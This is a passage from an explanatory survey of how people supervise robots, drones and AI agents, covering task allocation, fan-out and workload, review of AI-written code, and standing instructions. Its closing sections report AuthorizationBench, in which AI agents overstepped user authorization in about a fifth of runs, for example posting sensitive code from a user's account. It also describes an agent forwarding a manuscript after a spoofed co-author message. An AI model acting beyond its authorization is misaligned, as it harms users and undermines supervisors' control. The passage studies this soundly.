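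Defenders of levels can answer that the scale was never meant to describe a whole job. Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and in 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Designers can also measure a level's effect on the person, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed, even if the level doesn't capture teamwork. Johnson and colleagues agree that such measurements are useful but think the levels add only a label, since the designer still has to build each version and compare the results.

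An assigned level of autonomy determines whether an aircraft moves when the commander is silent, but only for one decision at a time. A designer who has set the level for every decision may still have left the commander no way to pass a tip to the route planner.

### Interdependence analysis of one task

The critics' own method, coactive design, uses a table as its main tool. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe using it to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot in a disaster scene over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose.

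The designer breaks the job into steps and lists what each step requires in knowledge, skill and sensing. For every step, the designer then rates each party twice. As a performer, a party may be able to do the step alone, do it unreliably, do part of it, or not do it at all. As a supporter, it may be unable to help, or its help may be essential, make success more likely, or save time. Simplified, the analysis of the hose task came out like this:

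| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can, from the video | A way to show the robot where the hose is |
| Take the steps towards it | Can | Cannot help with balance, because of the delay | Very reliable walking software |
| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | Controls that let either do it and the operator correct it |
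| Check the grip | Cannot | Can, with a suitable view | A view from beside the robot, since its hand hides the hose from its camera |

The table also shows where one party needs something from the other, whereas a list of strengths would only assign each row to one side. Johnson and colleagues turn each such need into three requirements. Each party must be able to see the relevant parts of the other's situation (observability), predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability).

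For the first row, the team built a virtual hose that the operator could drag onto the real one in the video to show the robot where to walk and reach. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections in five runs.

The team initially ignored the last two rows and learned from failures why they matter. It had recorded a successful grasp as a script, a fixed sequence of movements that the robot could replay. The script often failed because the robot couldn't position its hand reliably or tell whether it was holding the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. The team then played the script one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement. The operator could now notice an error but not fix it, so each failure still meant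 starting again. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any step.

During the five hose runs in the competition, the operator used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed to do what the operator wanted, but the team recovered each time. Removing controls that people seldom use can be dangerous. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a virtual arm, which turned red when a position was out of reach. The other 1% moved individual joints, and without them the team would have failed three of the five runs.

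The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, in a field of 26 teams from eight countries. The win is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in their walking software, their operators and many other ways. The scripts' record is more informative because the same team tried the same task with and without a way for the operator to step in.

Interdependence analysis can also improve the optimisation by showing that a task could be shared instead of assigned wholly to the commander or the machine. Suppose the machine gathers an informant's past reports, which lets commanders judge a tip just as well in 15 minutes instead of 25. The commander can then share B with the machine, do either A or C, and leave the rest to the machine. This gives a value of 35 within the 45 minutes, which regains the point lost to the reserve.

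The formula only compares the ways of working that somebody has listed, so it could not have produced that option by itself. The list also grows quickly. Four tasks with two options each give 16 plans, while three options each give 81. When the value of the routes depends on who judges the tip and when, each plan needs its own estimate. Treating the work as an assignment problem removes coordination problems only on paper. Johnson and colleagues quote the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who noted that if one takes the assignment problem literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated".

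### Letting a robot allocate the work

Even if a program divides work well, people may resent taking orders from it. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, expected workers to want some say in who did what. At MIT, they asked 24 people recruited around a university campus to lead a small team that assembled a Lego model.

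Each participant worked with a wheeled robot as co-leader and with a human assistant, played by one of the experimenters. The team had to fetch and inspect each of eight kits of parts before building it. The participant and the assistant could fetch and build, while the robot could only fetch. No two workers could use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. Participants first practised every task, so the planner knew how fast each one worked.

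Everyone then worked under three arrangements, in an order that varied between participants:

- manual, in which the participant assigned all the tasks;
- semi-autonomous, in which participants chose their own tasks and the robot divided the rest;
- autonomous, in which the robot assigned everything.

In all three, the robot's scheduling program decided the order of the work, so the experiment tested only who should allocate the tasks, which is one part of the planning.

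| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time (seconds) | Average assembly time (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Both | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Teams were fastest when the robot assigned everything. This saved nearly five minutes of planning and about one minute of assembly. Participants planned on paper and only once under each arrangement, so practice or a better tool might have narrowed the gap.

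Surprisingly, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, less willing if they shared the assigning with it, and least willing if they had to assign everything themselves. One said that planning for three workers had been a headache, but another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". A few suggested letting the robot assign tasks and people override it, an option the experiment hadn't included.

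When people had a say in dividing the tasks, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues suspect the cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will.

To find out whether the robot mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with a human co-leader, who worked at the robot's slow pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same program produced the schedule. Allocating by hand was again slowest. But participants no longer showed a clear preference about who should assign the tasks. When they chose only their own tasks, they took on about 11% less than the schedule would have given them, whereas participants working with the robot had taken on 12% more. They also agreed more strongly than those participants that their co-leader liked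 and appreciated them, and that the two of them trusted and respected each other. Giving the robot authority over the schedule improved participants' opinion of it more than giving the human co-leader the same authority improved their opinion of that person.

Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, but their experiments support a narrower claim. The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with a robot that posed no threat to their jobs. Factory workers who had to take its assignments for years might feel differently. The program had every fact it needed, including each person's measured speed, and nobody in the laboratory had extra knowledge like the commander's tip. People who do have such knowledge can sometimes do better than a program. The paper cites research on aircraft carrier decks in which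 veteran operators' rules of thumb beat an optimisation program.

The participants kept part of the supervisory role. The goal was fixed and obvious, and they could see for themselves whether the model was coming together. Letting a robot decide what the team should build would give it much more control than letting it decide who fetches the next kit.

### Managers that reallocate during the task

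The Lego teams divided the work once and then carried it out. Other researchers let the division change during the task, according to how each member is performing. In a simulation by Baber and colleagues, four software agents explore a maze, and the team's trust in each one rises or falls during the mission. An agent's trust score depends on whether it can do the job, how likely it is to succeed and whether it keeps to the team's goals and rules. If the most capable agent has a low score, the job may go to the next most capable.

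Baber and colleagues estimate capability by converting the colours of interdependence analysis into points from 0 to 3 and adding them up, which discards much of the information the analysis was meant to provide. Two of their four agents score 9 as performers, but one cannot collect the tokens scattered around the maze and the other can barely help a trapped teammate, so the total is a poor guide to which of them should get the next task. In the simulation, trust scores changed as intended, but the researchers don't report whether teams performed better as a result.

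In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) had a program, called the manager, learn from experience which of two drivers, one human and one automated, should control a car. The manager acts only when the car breaks a limit by going too fast or getting too close to another vehicle. It then either keeps the current driver or switches to the other.

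The manager learns through reinforcement learning, trying choices and adjusting to the rewards that follow. It is rewarded when the car reaches its destination and penalized for each broken limit, with weights of 5 for speed, 20 for closeness and 75 for a collision. It doesn't need a model of how either driver makes decisions. Its only inputs are the situation when a limit is broken and the outcome after it picks a driver. Because broken limits reduce its reward, it also learns to favor drivers who won't need another intervention soon.

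Fuchs and colleagues simulated both drivers, including the human, and gave them different weaknesses. They sent the car through a junction without traffic lights, where two other cars made no effort to avoid it. When one driver made no errors, the manager learned to rely on that driver. Another test paired a human who saw poorly in the dark outside the headlights with an automated driver that often missed cars of a certain colour. Neither was reliable, but they tended to fail at different moments. In one version of this test, the managed team's success rate was more than 54% higher than the better driver's on right turns and more than 175% higher on left turns. The left-turn figure conflicts with the paper's abstract, which puts the managed team's best performance at about 187% of the best single driver's, a gain of only 87%.

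These gains show that two unreliable drivers can make a much better team if a manager switches between them at the right moments. A real person might not do as well as the simulated driver, which takes over instantly and drives as well as ever. A person would first have to look up, find the other cars and work out what they were doing. The manager would hand over only after the car was already too fast or too close, so by the time the person was ready, it might be too late to recover, even if the manager had picked the right driver.

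## Fitting the machines' activity to the supervisor's capacity

Leaving spare time in a plan protects the supervisor at the start, but machines that act ahead keep starting new tasks, and the supervisor has to notice, check and perhaps correct each one. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can run without attention and how much attention it then needs. Both change during the day, so some systems also estimate how busy the person is and shift work between person and machine accordingly.

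### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The usual measures come from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), start from the observation that a robot's performance declines once its user stops attending to it. A simple robot that travels in whatever direction it is given makes good progress until it meets a tree, and then it stands still. Neglect time is how long a machine stays above an acceptable level of performance without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. The number of machines one person can run at once is the fan-out:

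fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a patrol drone flies well for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of the supervisor's time. That is a fifth of each 15-minute cycle, so the fan-out is 5. Doubling the neglect time to 24 minutes would raise the fan-out to 9, and so would halving the interaction time to 90 seconds.

Neglect time can be misleading by itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach its destination. A robot that reasons from instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves. Trust also matters, because people who distrust a robot step in before it needs them.

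Interaction time is hard to measure because people spend much of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore calculate it from two measurements, the number of robots a person keeps active and how long each robot stays active.

In practice, people manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. A task with two targets can't occupy more than two robots, and robots that start in the same place get in each other's way. The supervisor also has to remember what each robot was doing, so every interaction takes longer as the team grows.

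### Waiting, and machines that fail together

A machine that needs help usually has to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added this delay to the calculation:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, this formula gives the same answer as the first. If each drone waits three minutes, the fan-out drops from 5 to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3.

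*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) summarises three sources of delay. A drone may wait because the supervisor is dealing with other drones, is working out what to do about this one, or hasn't yet responded to a change in the situation. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of identical, independent drones, the last of these delays, a loss of situation awareness, caused the most waiting. Including all three delays cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%.

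Management by exception should shorten the queue for the supervisor's attention, but delays from lost awareness still reduced capacity by 36%. Even when machines can act ahead without approval, supervisors still have to notice when one needs attention.

Both formulas also use averages. With five drones that each need three minutes in every 15, the supervisor is busy all the time, and this works only if the drones take turns perfectly. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 3.7 minutes for five drones and 1.4 minutes for three. Waiting time therefore depends on team size, which the formula is supposed to provide.

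The formulas overstate capacity most when several machines fail together. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that their model assumes robots doing independent tasks. Drones that share a weather feed, a radio network or a planning program don't fail independently. Suppose the feed fails at 14:00 and each of five drones needs three minutes of the supervisor's attention. The supervisor finishes with the first at 14:03 and the last at 14:15. If no drone can be recovered after 14:10, the supervisor saves three and loses two.

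To prepare for a failure that affects every drone at once, a designer can work out how many drones one supervisor could recover in time. This is the time left before recovery becomes impossible, divided by the time the supervisor needs for each drone. If the supervisor has ten minutes and each drone takes three, the limit is three drones, however long they normally fly unattended. The limit is higher if a single order can bring them all home.

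### One commander and a hundred robots

By the first formula, a person who spent three minutes on each of 100 robots would need every robot to run unattended for almost five hours. In DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, many of the robots' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. One person could still supervise about 100 robots because they rarely dealt with them individually.

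*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the last field exercise, held at an army training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the mock town, and sent small ground and air robots to survey buildings and find targets. The commander could use a prepared plan to launch many robots with one signal, or order a survey of a building and let the software pick suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, tried to get round blockages, and flew home by themselves when their batteries ran low.

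A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while other sensors picked up speech and background noise. Software used these signals to estimate overall workload every five seconds and classed a score of 60 or more as overload. The commanders reached that threshold in eight of the 12 shifts with usable data.

| Period | Estimates | In overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
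| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with official visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |

The paper gives the last figure as 3.2%, apparently because it divides the overload readings by the normal ones instead of by the total. On 16 November, the commander deployed 74 different robots while the visitors watched and 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. These counts include every robot used over a period, not just those moving at the same time. The opening plan had eight group orders, which is much closer to the number of things a person can track.

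The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when a shared network failure had kept almost every robot on the ground. The commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated robots instead, but the system still wasn't working properly.

Workload also rose when the commanders couldn't rely on the software to choose robots. Once, a commander had to select only simulated robots by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger nearby staff. Choosing by hand brings back the time spent on each robot, which group orders had removed. The same commander recalled that they were "flying blind" when position reports arrived half a minute late.

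Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. The exercise shows that it can be done, but both commanders who did it had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. Stress appears to have inflated the physical part of the workload score. The researchers also didn't test whether the commanders made worse decisions when overloaded, which is what a designer would most want to know.

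The commander also had help from colleagues, who watched for danger, changed batteries, relayed requests and ran the software that passed on orders. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), settled on five human roles. Its commander set objectives and adjusted the plan, and a separate operator gave the swarm orders. An engineer looked after the robots' condition, and the other two roles covered work in the field.

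### Adapting to an overloaded or idle supervisor

Adams and colleagues estimated workload but did not use it to change anything during the missions. Adaptive automation does, by changing how much the machines do while the work is under way. The signal for a shift can be:

- a task event, such as a fourth boat appearing on the radar. This is easy to detect and predict, but the same event may overwhelm one supervisor and barely trouble another.
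- the person's performance, such as missed alerts. It reflects the individual, though by the time it drops, something has already gone wrong.
- physiology, such as heart rate or brain activity. It gives a continuous signal and may reveal strain before any mistake, but a frightened person can look like a busy one.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested the use of a person's performance as a signal for when to provide automated help. In a simulated reconnaissance mission, participants identified targets in drone images, planned routes for ground robots, answered messages and watched for changes on the display. The study compared having no help, having software that recognised targets throughout, and having that software switch on only when the participant's detection of changes fell below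 a threshold.

Constant help and help given only when needed both improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload. Help given only when needed had a larger effect on change detection and workload. This suggests that the timing of automation matters as well as the amount. However, the system could score participants only because the experimenters had planted the changes and knew which ones participants missed. The software in a real command centre seldom has that information, and if it did, it could point out the missed changes directly.

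In a 2004 experiment, David Kaber and Mica Endsley examined what to automate and for how long. Participants performed a dynamic control task while monitoring a second display. The researchers varied how much the computer did in the control task and whether it did so for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They also tested fully manual and fully automated control. Automation switched on and off on a schedule rather than in response to the participant's workload.

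Performance and situation awareness in the control task depended mainly on how much the computer did. A low level of automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave better awareness but didn't improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected how hard the control task felt and how well people monitored the second display. Their monitoring improved when the automated periods were longer. But combining the best level with the best duration didn't give the best result, so a designer can't choose them separately.

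Surveillance analysts may have to follow several video and message feeds at once. Mobility Engineering's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a project for the US Air Force in which an "Autonomous Manager" moves tasks between an analyst and automation, based on task performance and bodily signs of workload. Mary Frame and Alan Boydstun of the Wright State Research Institute tested the manager's decision rules on simulated scenarios, including some in which average performance varied widely. Simulation let them try far more cases than they could have with volunteers, but it can't show how real analysts react when tasks are added or taken away. The published summary gives no figures for the improvement.

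Some evidence comes from an experiment with human participants by Jamison Heard and others, which Adams and colleagues describe. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft, sometimes walking around a table to reach its displays. The system used live estimates of their workload to choose how much to automate and how to interact with them, and overall performance improved. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological signals with behaviour, which could help to distinguish a busy supervisor from an anxious one.

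A system that reacts to every reading will switch back and forth. Suppose it takes over route planning only while the workload score is 60 or higher, and five successive readings are 58, 61, 59, 62 and 57. At the OFFSET rate of one reading every five seconds, it would switch four times in 20 seconds. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. The machine might take the task at 60 but hand it back only when the score falls below 50. Averaging the readings over a minute and keeping each division of tasks for at least five minutes would reduce switching further, but would also slow the response to a real emergency.

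Even then, the help itself lowers the score. If the machine takes over route planning and the score falls to 45, handing the task back may raise it straight back to 60. A better rule would return the task based on demand, for example once the number of boats has fallen.

Supervisors can also have too little to do, and their attention then tends to drift. When a supervisor is underloaded, the system can give tasks back or have the supervisor check work it would otherwise finish alone. The OFFSET readings never fell into the range the researchers classed as underload, so they provide no evidence of how well this works.

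Giving more work to machines that act ahead when the supervisor is overloaded may leave the supervisor with more unexpected actions to check at the busiest time. A system could instead postpone optional actions, hold back notices that can wait, or call in another person. In the final OFFSET shift, two commanders split the town between them. The commander monitored by the researchers stayed below the overload threshold throughout and felt that sharing had reduced the workload. The other, who had no sensors, felt busier because the two had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what.

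### Who should control the shift

Researchers call automation adaptive if the machine decides when to shift the work, and adaptable if the person does. One argument for letting the machine decide is that delegating takes attention, which an overloaded supervisor lacks. People may also misjudge their own state. On 16 November, the OFFSET commander rated their workload lower than the software did in eight of 13 comparisons, although the study doesn't show which was right.

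In experiments that Nathan Bailey, Mark Scerbo and colleagues published in 2006, one group used a system that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control based on their brain activity, while another group did the switching themselves. The first group had lower workload and better awareness of instrument settings. This is direct evidence for letting the machine control the switching, but it comes from a laboratory task in which participants had no advance knowledge that the system lacked.

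A naval commander often knows of upcoming demands that the sensors don't show. Someone who expects an informant to call in ten minutes may want to hand over route planning now, while things are quiet. If the software shifts a task without being asked, the commander also has to notice and understand the change. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman argued in 2007 for letting supervisors delegate much as a coach calls plays, giving a broad instruction when busy and more detail when there is time. The OFFSET commanders' group orders work in a similar way, and they take little attention as long as the software can choose which robots carry them out.

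The two positions are easier to reconcile if moving a task to the machine is treated differently from handing it back. Taking a routine task from an overloaded person is fairly safe if the supervisor agreed to the conditions beforehand and can see that it has happened. Handing a task back is riskier because the person may be looking elsewhere, as with the driver who has to take over a car already too close to another. The machine should therefore keep the task until the person accepts it, or move to a safe state if nobody does.

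### When agents produce more than people can review

The best measurements so far of people supervising a growing volume of AI work come from software development. Developers submit code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

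| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change (lines) | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold rise in output to developers' own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI also caused.

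The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI didn't see a larger share of reversals in their own work. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that oversight still worked, because a reversal requires someone to notice a fault and decide to undo the change. The share leaves out faults that nobody has found and those that a developer repairs with a new change.

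Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones from AI. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The flat reversal rate is therefore consistent with two explanations. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, with automated reviewers catching enough of the rest, or faults may be building up in code that fewer people have read. Thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the lightly reviewed changes afterwards would help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

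The fan-out formula can't distinguish these accounts either. Suppose an agent works alone for an hour and produces a change that takes 20 minutes to read properly. One person can supervise four such agents. If the person instead glances at each change for two minutes and approves it, the calculated fan-out rises to 31. Interaction time can fall because a better interface makes checking quicker or because the person has stopped checking. A fan-out figure therefore means little without a measure of how good the supervision was.

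*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar strains in open-source projects for AI research and development. The median amount of code from regular contributors rose 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but at fewer than 30% of those from people whom the study classes as fleet operators. That group's rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, so AI can't explain the whole gap. For other AI-assisted work, weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

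Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds hardly differed, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

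Adding AI reviewers is the obvious remedy, and the company's experience shows that it keeps changes moving, but it is less clear whether it relieves people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty with volume. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because their load is heavy, so the survey can't show how much worse the difficulty would have been without it. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

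In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) proposes a design closer to the OFFSET group orders. One agent divides a job among others, and the user sees progress towards each goal instead of every step. For example, if a flight clashes with an evening show, the system flags the conflict, suggests fixes and pauses only the affected work. Zhou has not yet tested the design with users. The design should give users fewer things to watch, but an error by the coordinating agent could spread to everything below it.

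Military staffs may soon face the same problem with less time to recover. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that delegation among agents can add to the supervisor's load while shortening the time available to intervene. It also argues that a person's presence at the console doesn't establish that anyone is overseeing the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

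He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output. A company would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads any more. It would also decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, instead of leaving that choice to whichever reviewer has the longest queue.

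## Setting goals and limits before the machine acts

When a machine acts too fast or too often for anyone to check each action, supervisors need to control it in advance. They do this through standing instructions, which are the goals, rules, permissions and limits that the machine works under until someone changes them. For example, a company can decide in advance which of its agents' code changes can skip human review. Standing instructions also include escalation conditions, under which the machine must stop and bring in the supervisor.

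### Five ways to delegate

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, starts from the way people direct other people and divides a supervisor's instructions into five kinds. The commander of the four patrol aircraft could use all of them:

| Kind of instruction | What the commander might write |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find any smuggler's boat that enters the area today. |
| Plan | Fly the standard storm search. |
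| Prohibition | Never leave the northern sector empty. |
| Stipulation | Have one aircraft over the strait at 16:00. |
| Policy | A boat that an informant has reported is worth three that the forecast predicts. |

With the first four, the machine must either comply or report that it can't. A policy ranks outcomes instead of specifying one, so it can cover situations the supervisor did not foresee.

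A prohibition can also prepare the team for events the commander did not foresee. At 14:00 the forecast points south, but a rule forbids sending every aircraft there, so one stays in the north. When the tip about a northern boat arrives, that aircraft is already in the area. The drawback is that the south has one aircraft fewer on every day when the forecast is right.

### Calling a play

Playbook is software based on Miller and Parasuraman's idea of delegating the way a coach calls plays, and it is meant to make such instructions quick to give. Each play is a named task that divides into smaller tasks. The supervisor and the planning program use the same breakdown, so a play's name refers to the same tasks for both.

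Miller describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. The supervisor works through these steps:

1. Choose a play, such as "Airfield Denial". The planner already has the outline, which is to fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps with a strike on air defences as well.
2. Mark the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map, because the planner cannot guess these.
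3. Hand the plan over for completion, or open any part of it and add detail. The supervisor might choose particular aircraft, have them fly in formation or limit their altitude after take-off.
4. Let the planner fill in whatever is left. If the target is too far away for the fuel available, the planner reports that it has no workable plan.

A supervisor could plan a mission for several aircraft with as few as five selections. A supervisor who had more time, or trusted the planner less, could specify nearly every movement in the same mission.

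The prototype handled only plans and stipulations. Miller's group put policies into a separate system that allocated capacity on a battlefield network. A commander could give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but give 0.8 to requests from a reconnaissance task for data from a certain satellite. The software applied the first matching rule, so the specific rule had to come first; otherwise, the reconnaissance request would have scored only 0.2. If one commander rated a request at 0.7 and a superior rated it at 0.5, the system could average the two or treat the superior's figure as a ceiling.

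Miller had not yet tested these systems rigorously with users and concedes that delegating to a poor subordinate can create more work than it saves.

### The RoboFlag experiments

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested users in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, steer robots by setting points on a map, or do both.

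In the first of three experiments, participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, participants did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, although they rated their workload slightly higher. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an order could be and whether a play could go to one robot or to several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

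One possible explanation is that a supervisor of eight robots has no attention left for choosing how much detail to give. The OFFSET commanders handled about 100 robots with group orders, but they had prepared much of their plan before the shift began. A designer who expects busy periods should therefore let the supervisor fill in the details beforehand instead of relying on a flexible interface at the time.

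### Standing instructions for a secretary agent

Plays work where designers can list the tasks in advance. But an agent that answers email gets requests that nobody has listed, and its supervisor usually instructs it in ordinary language. Baum and colleagues propose structuring such instructions as a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content: the purposes of the work, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it should escalate.

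The research-group leader in their example might give her secretary agent these standing instructions (the wording and the numbers are invented):

| Content | Instructions to the agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Sort my mail, draft routine replies and arrange meetings. If these compete for time in my calendar, students come first. |
| Boundaries | You may accept or decline meetings of up to an hour. Never delete a message. Never send an unpublished manuscript to anyone who is not one of its authors. |
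| Considerations | Supervising students matters more to me than press coverage. Decline press requests I haven't invited, unless I already work with the person. |
| Escalation conditions | Stop and ask me before you decline the same student twice in a month, if two instructions conflict, or if you can't tell who a sender is. |

The escalation condition about students addresses a problem that can't be seen in any single message. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. The group leader would never have agreed to that, but nobody asked her. The condition requires the agent to ask her before the second refusal, while the student can still get a meeting.

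The exception for press requests shows why Baum and colleagues want instructions to include reasons as well as rules. If a journalist turns out to be an old collaborator, the right answer changes, and no list of rules can cover every such fact. An agent given the reason for a rule can use that reason when the rule doesn't fit. Much of what belongs in the instructions comes with the supervisor's job, including her duty to her students and her institution's confidentiality rules. She may not think to write these down until the agent breaks one.

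For that reason, Baum and colleagues describe a repeating cycle. The supervisor writes the instructions and, where the tools allow, tests them on simulated messages. The agent then works within them. Afterwards the supervisor inspects the record for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the instructions. If the record shows many supervision meetings at seven in the evening, for example, she adds a rule about hours. Some inspections happen daily and others every few months, or when her job changes.

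### Four places where control can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which this cycle can break down. The rule about unpublished manuscripts could fail at any of them:

- **Specification.** The supervisor leaves something out. The rule covers sending a manuscript but not describing its results, so the agent summarises the main finding in a reply.
- **Translation.** The instruction is sound, but the product turns it into something else. If the software blocks only files with "draft" in their names, a manuscript called "final version" goes out.
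- **Compliance.** The agent has the rule in usable form and sends the manuscript anyway, perhaps because a message from a stranger claims to come from a co-author.
- **Inspection.** The record shows that the agent has forwarded six manuscripts, and nobody reads it.

Each failure needs a different repair. For example, rewriting the rule more forcefully won't fix a faulty file filter. The type of failure also affects who has to explain what happened. Baum and colleagues hold the supervisor answerable for poor instructions and careless inspection, and the provider for failures of translation and compliance. If the provider's records are unreadable, the provider is also answerable for the failed inspection.

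Baum and colleagues use "answerable" to mean owing an explanation to the people affected, which is separate from deserving blame. They argue that a supervisor owes this explanation even when her instructions were adequate and nobody could have foreseen the leak. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had the opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues adopt the reply of their co-author Maximilian Kiener that the opportunity to take precautions beforehand is enough. Giving supervisors the duty to explain may encourage them to take care. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay for the damage.

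### How often agents exceed their authority

Compliance is the easiest of the four to measure. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measures it with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions and used them to build 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

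Each task has a so-called authorization contract, made up of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and one or more actions outside the instruction. An agent oversteps if it takes any of those actions, whether or not harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, so the run counts as both completing the task and overstepping.

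The test environment left the forbidden actions possible but always offered a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered a warning. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The models overstepped in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs (19.2%), with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations.

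| Model | Tasks completed | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
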